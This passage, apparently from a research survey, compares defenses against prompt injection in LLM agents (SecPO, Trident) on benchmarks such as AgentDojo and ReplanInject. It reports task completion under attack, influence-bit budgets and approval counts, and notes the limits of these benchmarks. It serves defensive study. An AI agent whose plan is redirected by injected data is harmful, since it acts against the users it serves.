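The trained model in *SecPO* completed 43 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same number as without the training. An agent with no declared plan can evidently handle most of these tasks, but its resistance to attacks then depends on the training, which offers no guarantee comparable to a fixed program's.

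The influence and feedback budgets in *Trident* give a finer measure than a yes-or-no label. On ReplanInject, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 bits of feedback. AgentDojo runs used fewer. These figures count the bits the answers could have carried, so they may overstate how much the data changed the plan.

The developers then replayed the ReplanInject runs under attack with each of the two budgets capped at 32 bits, and counted any run that exceeded a cap as a failure. The share of tasks completed fell from 54.2% to 49.0% with GPT-4.1, and by 8 to 15 percentage points with the other three models. A planner that knew about the caps might have asked fewer questions, so the real loss could be smaller.

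Such tasks also require more of the user's attention. Trident requested 0.91 to 1.25 approvals per attacked run on ReplanInject, about twice as many as on AgentDojo.

### Benchmarks and real requests

None of these studies sampled what real users ask agents to do, so they don't show what share of everyday tasks people could declare in advance. Li and colleagues chose their 60 tasks for requiring replanning, so their results don't show how common such tasks are. The same limitation applies to ReplanInject and to the 14 tasks in Cintra. Piet and colleagues conclude that fixed programs can support the vast majority of web interactions, but this conclusion depends on the websites and questions chosen for one benchmark. Ma and colleagues state that typical use falls into the less precisely specified groups because users leave details to the agent, but they give no usage data.

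A better estimate would need a sample of real requests and a record of the tools each agent had. Several people would have to classify each request independently, after agreeing on whether a branch counts as replanning.

It would also help to count separately the tasks that change something and those that only look something up. In 16 of the 17 fully specified tasks in the three AgentDojo suites, the user asks only for information, such as the best-rated restaurant in Paris or last March's spending. In the remaining one, a user who has moved house supplies the new address, the landlord's account number and the rent. In the other tasks where the agent has to pay, book or send something, the user leaves at least one detail for it to find.
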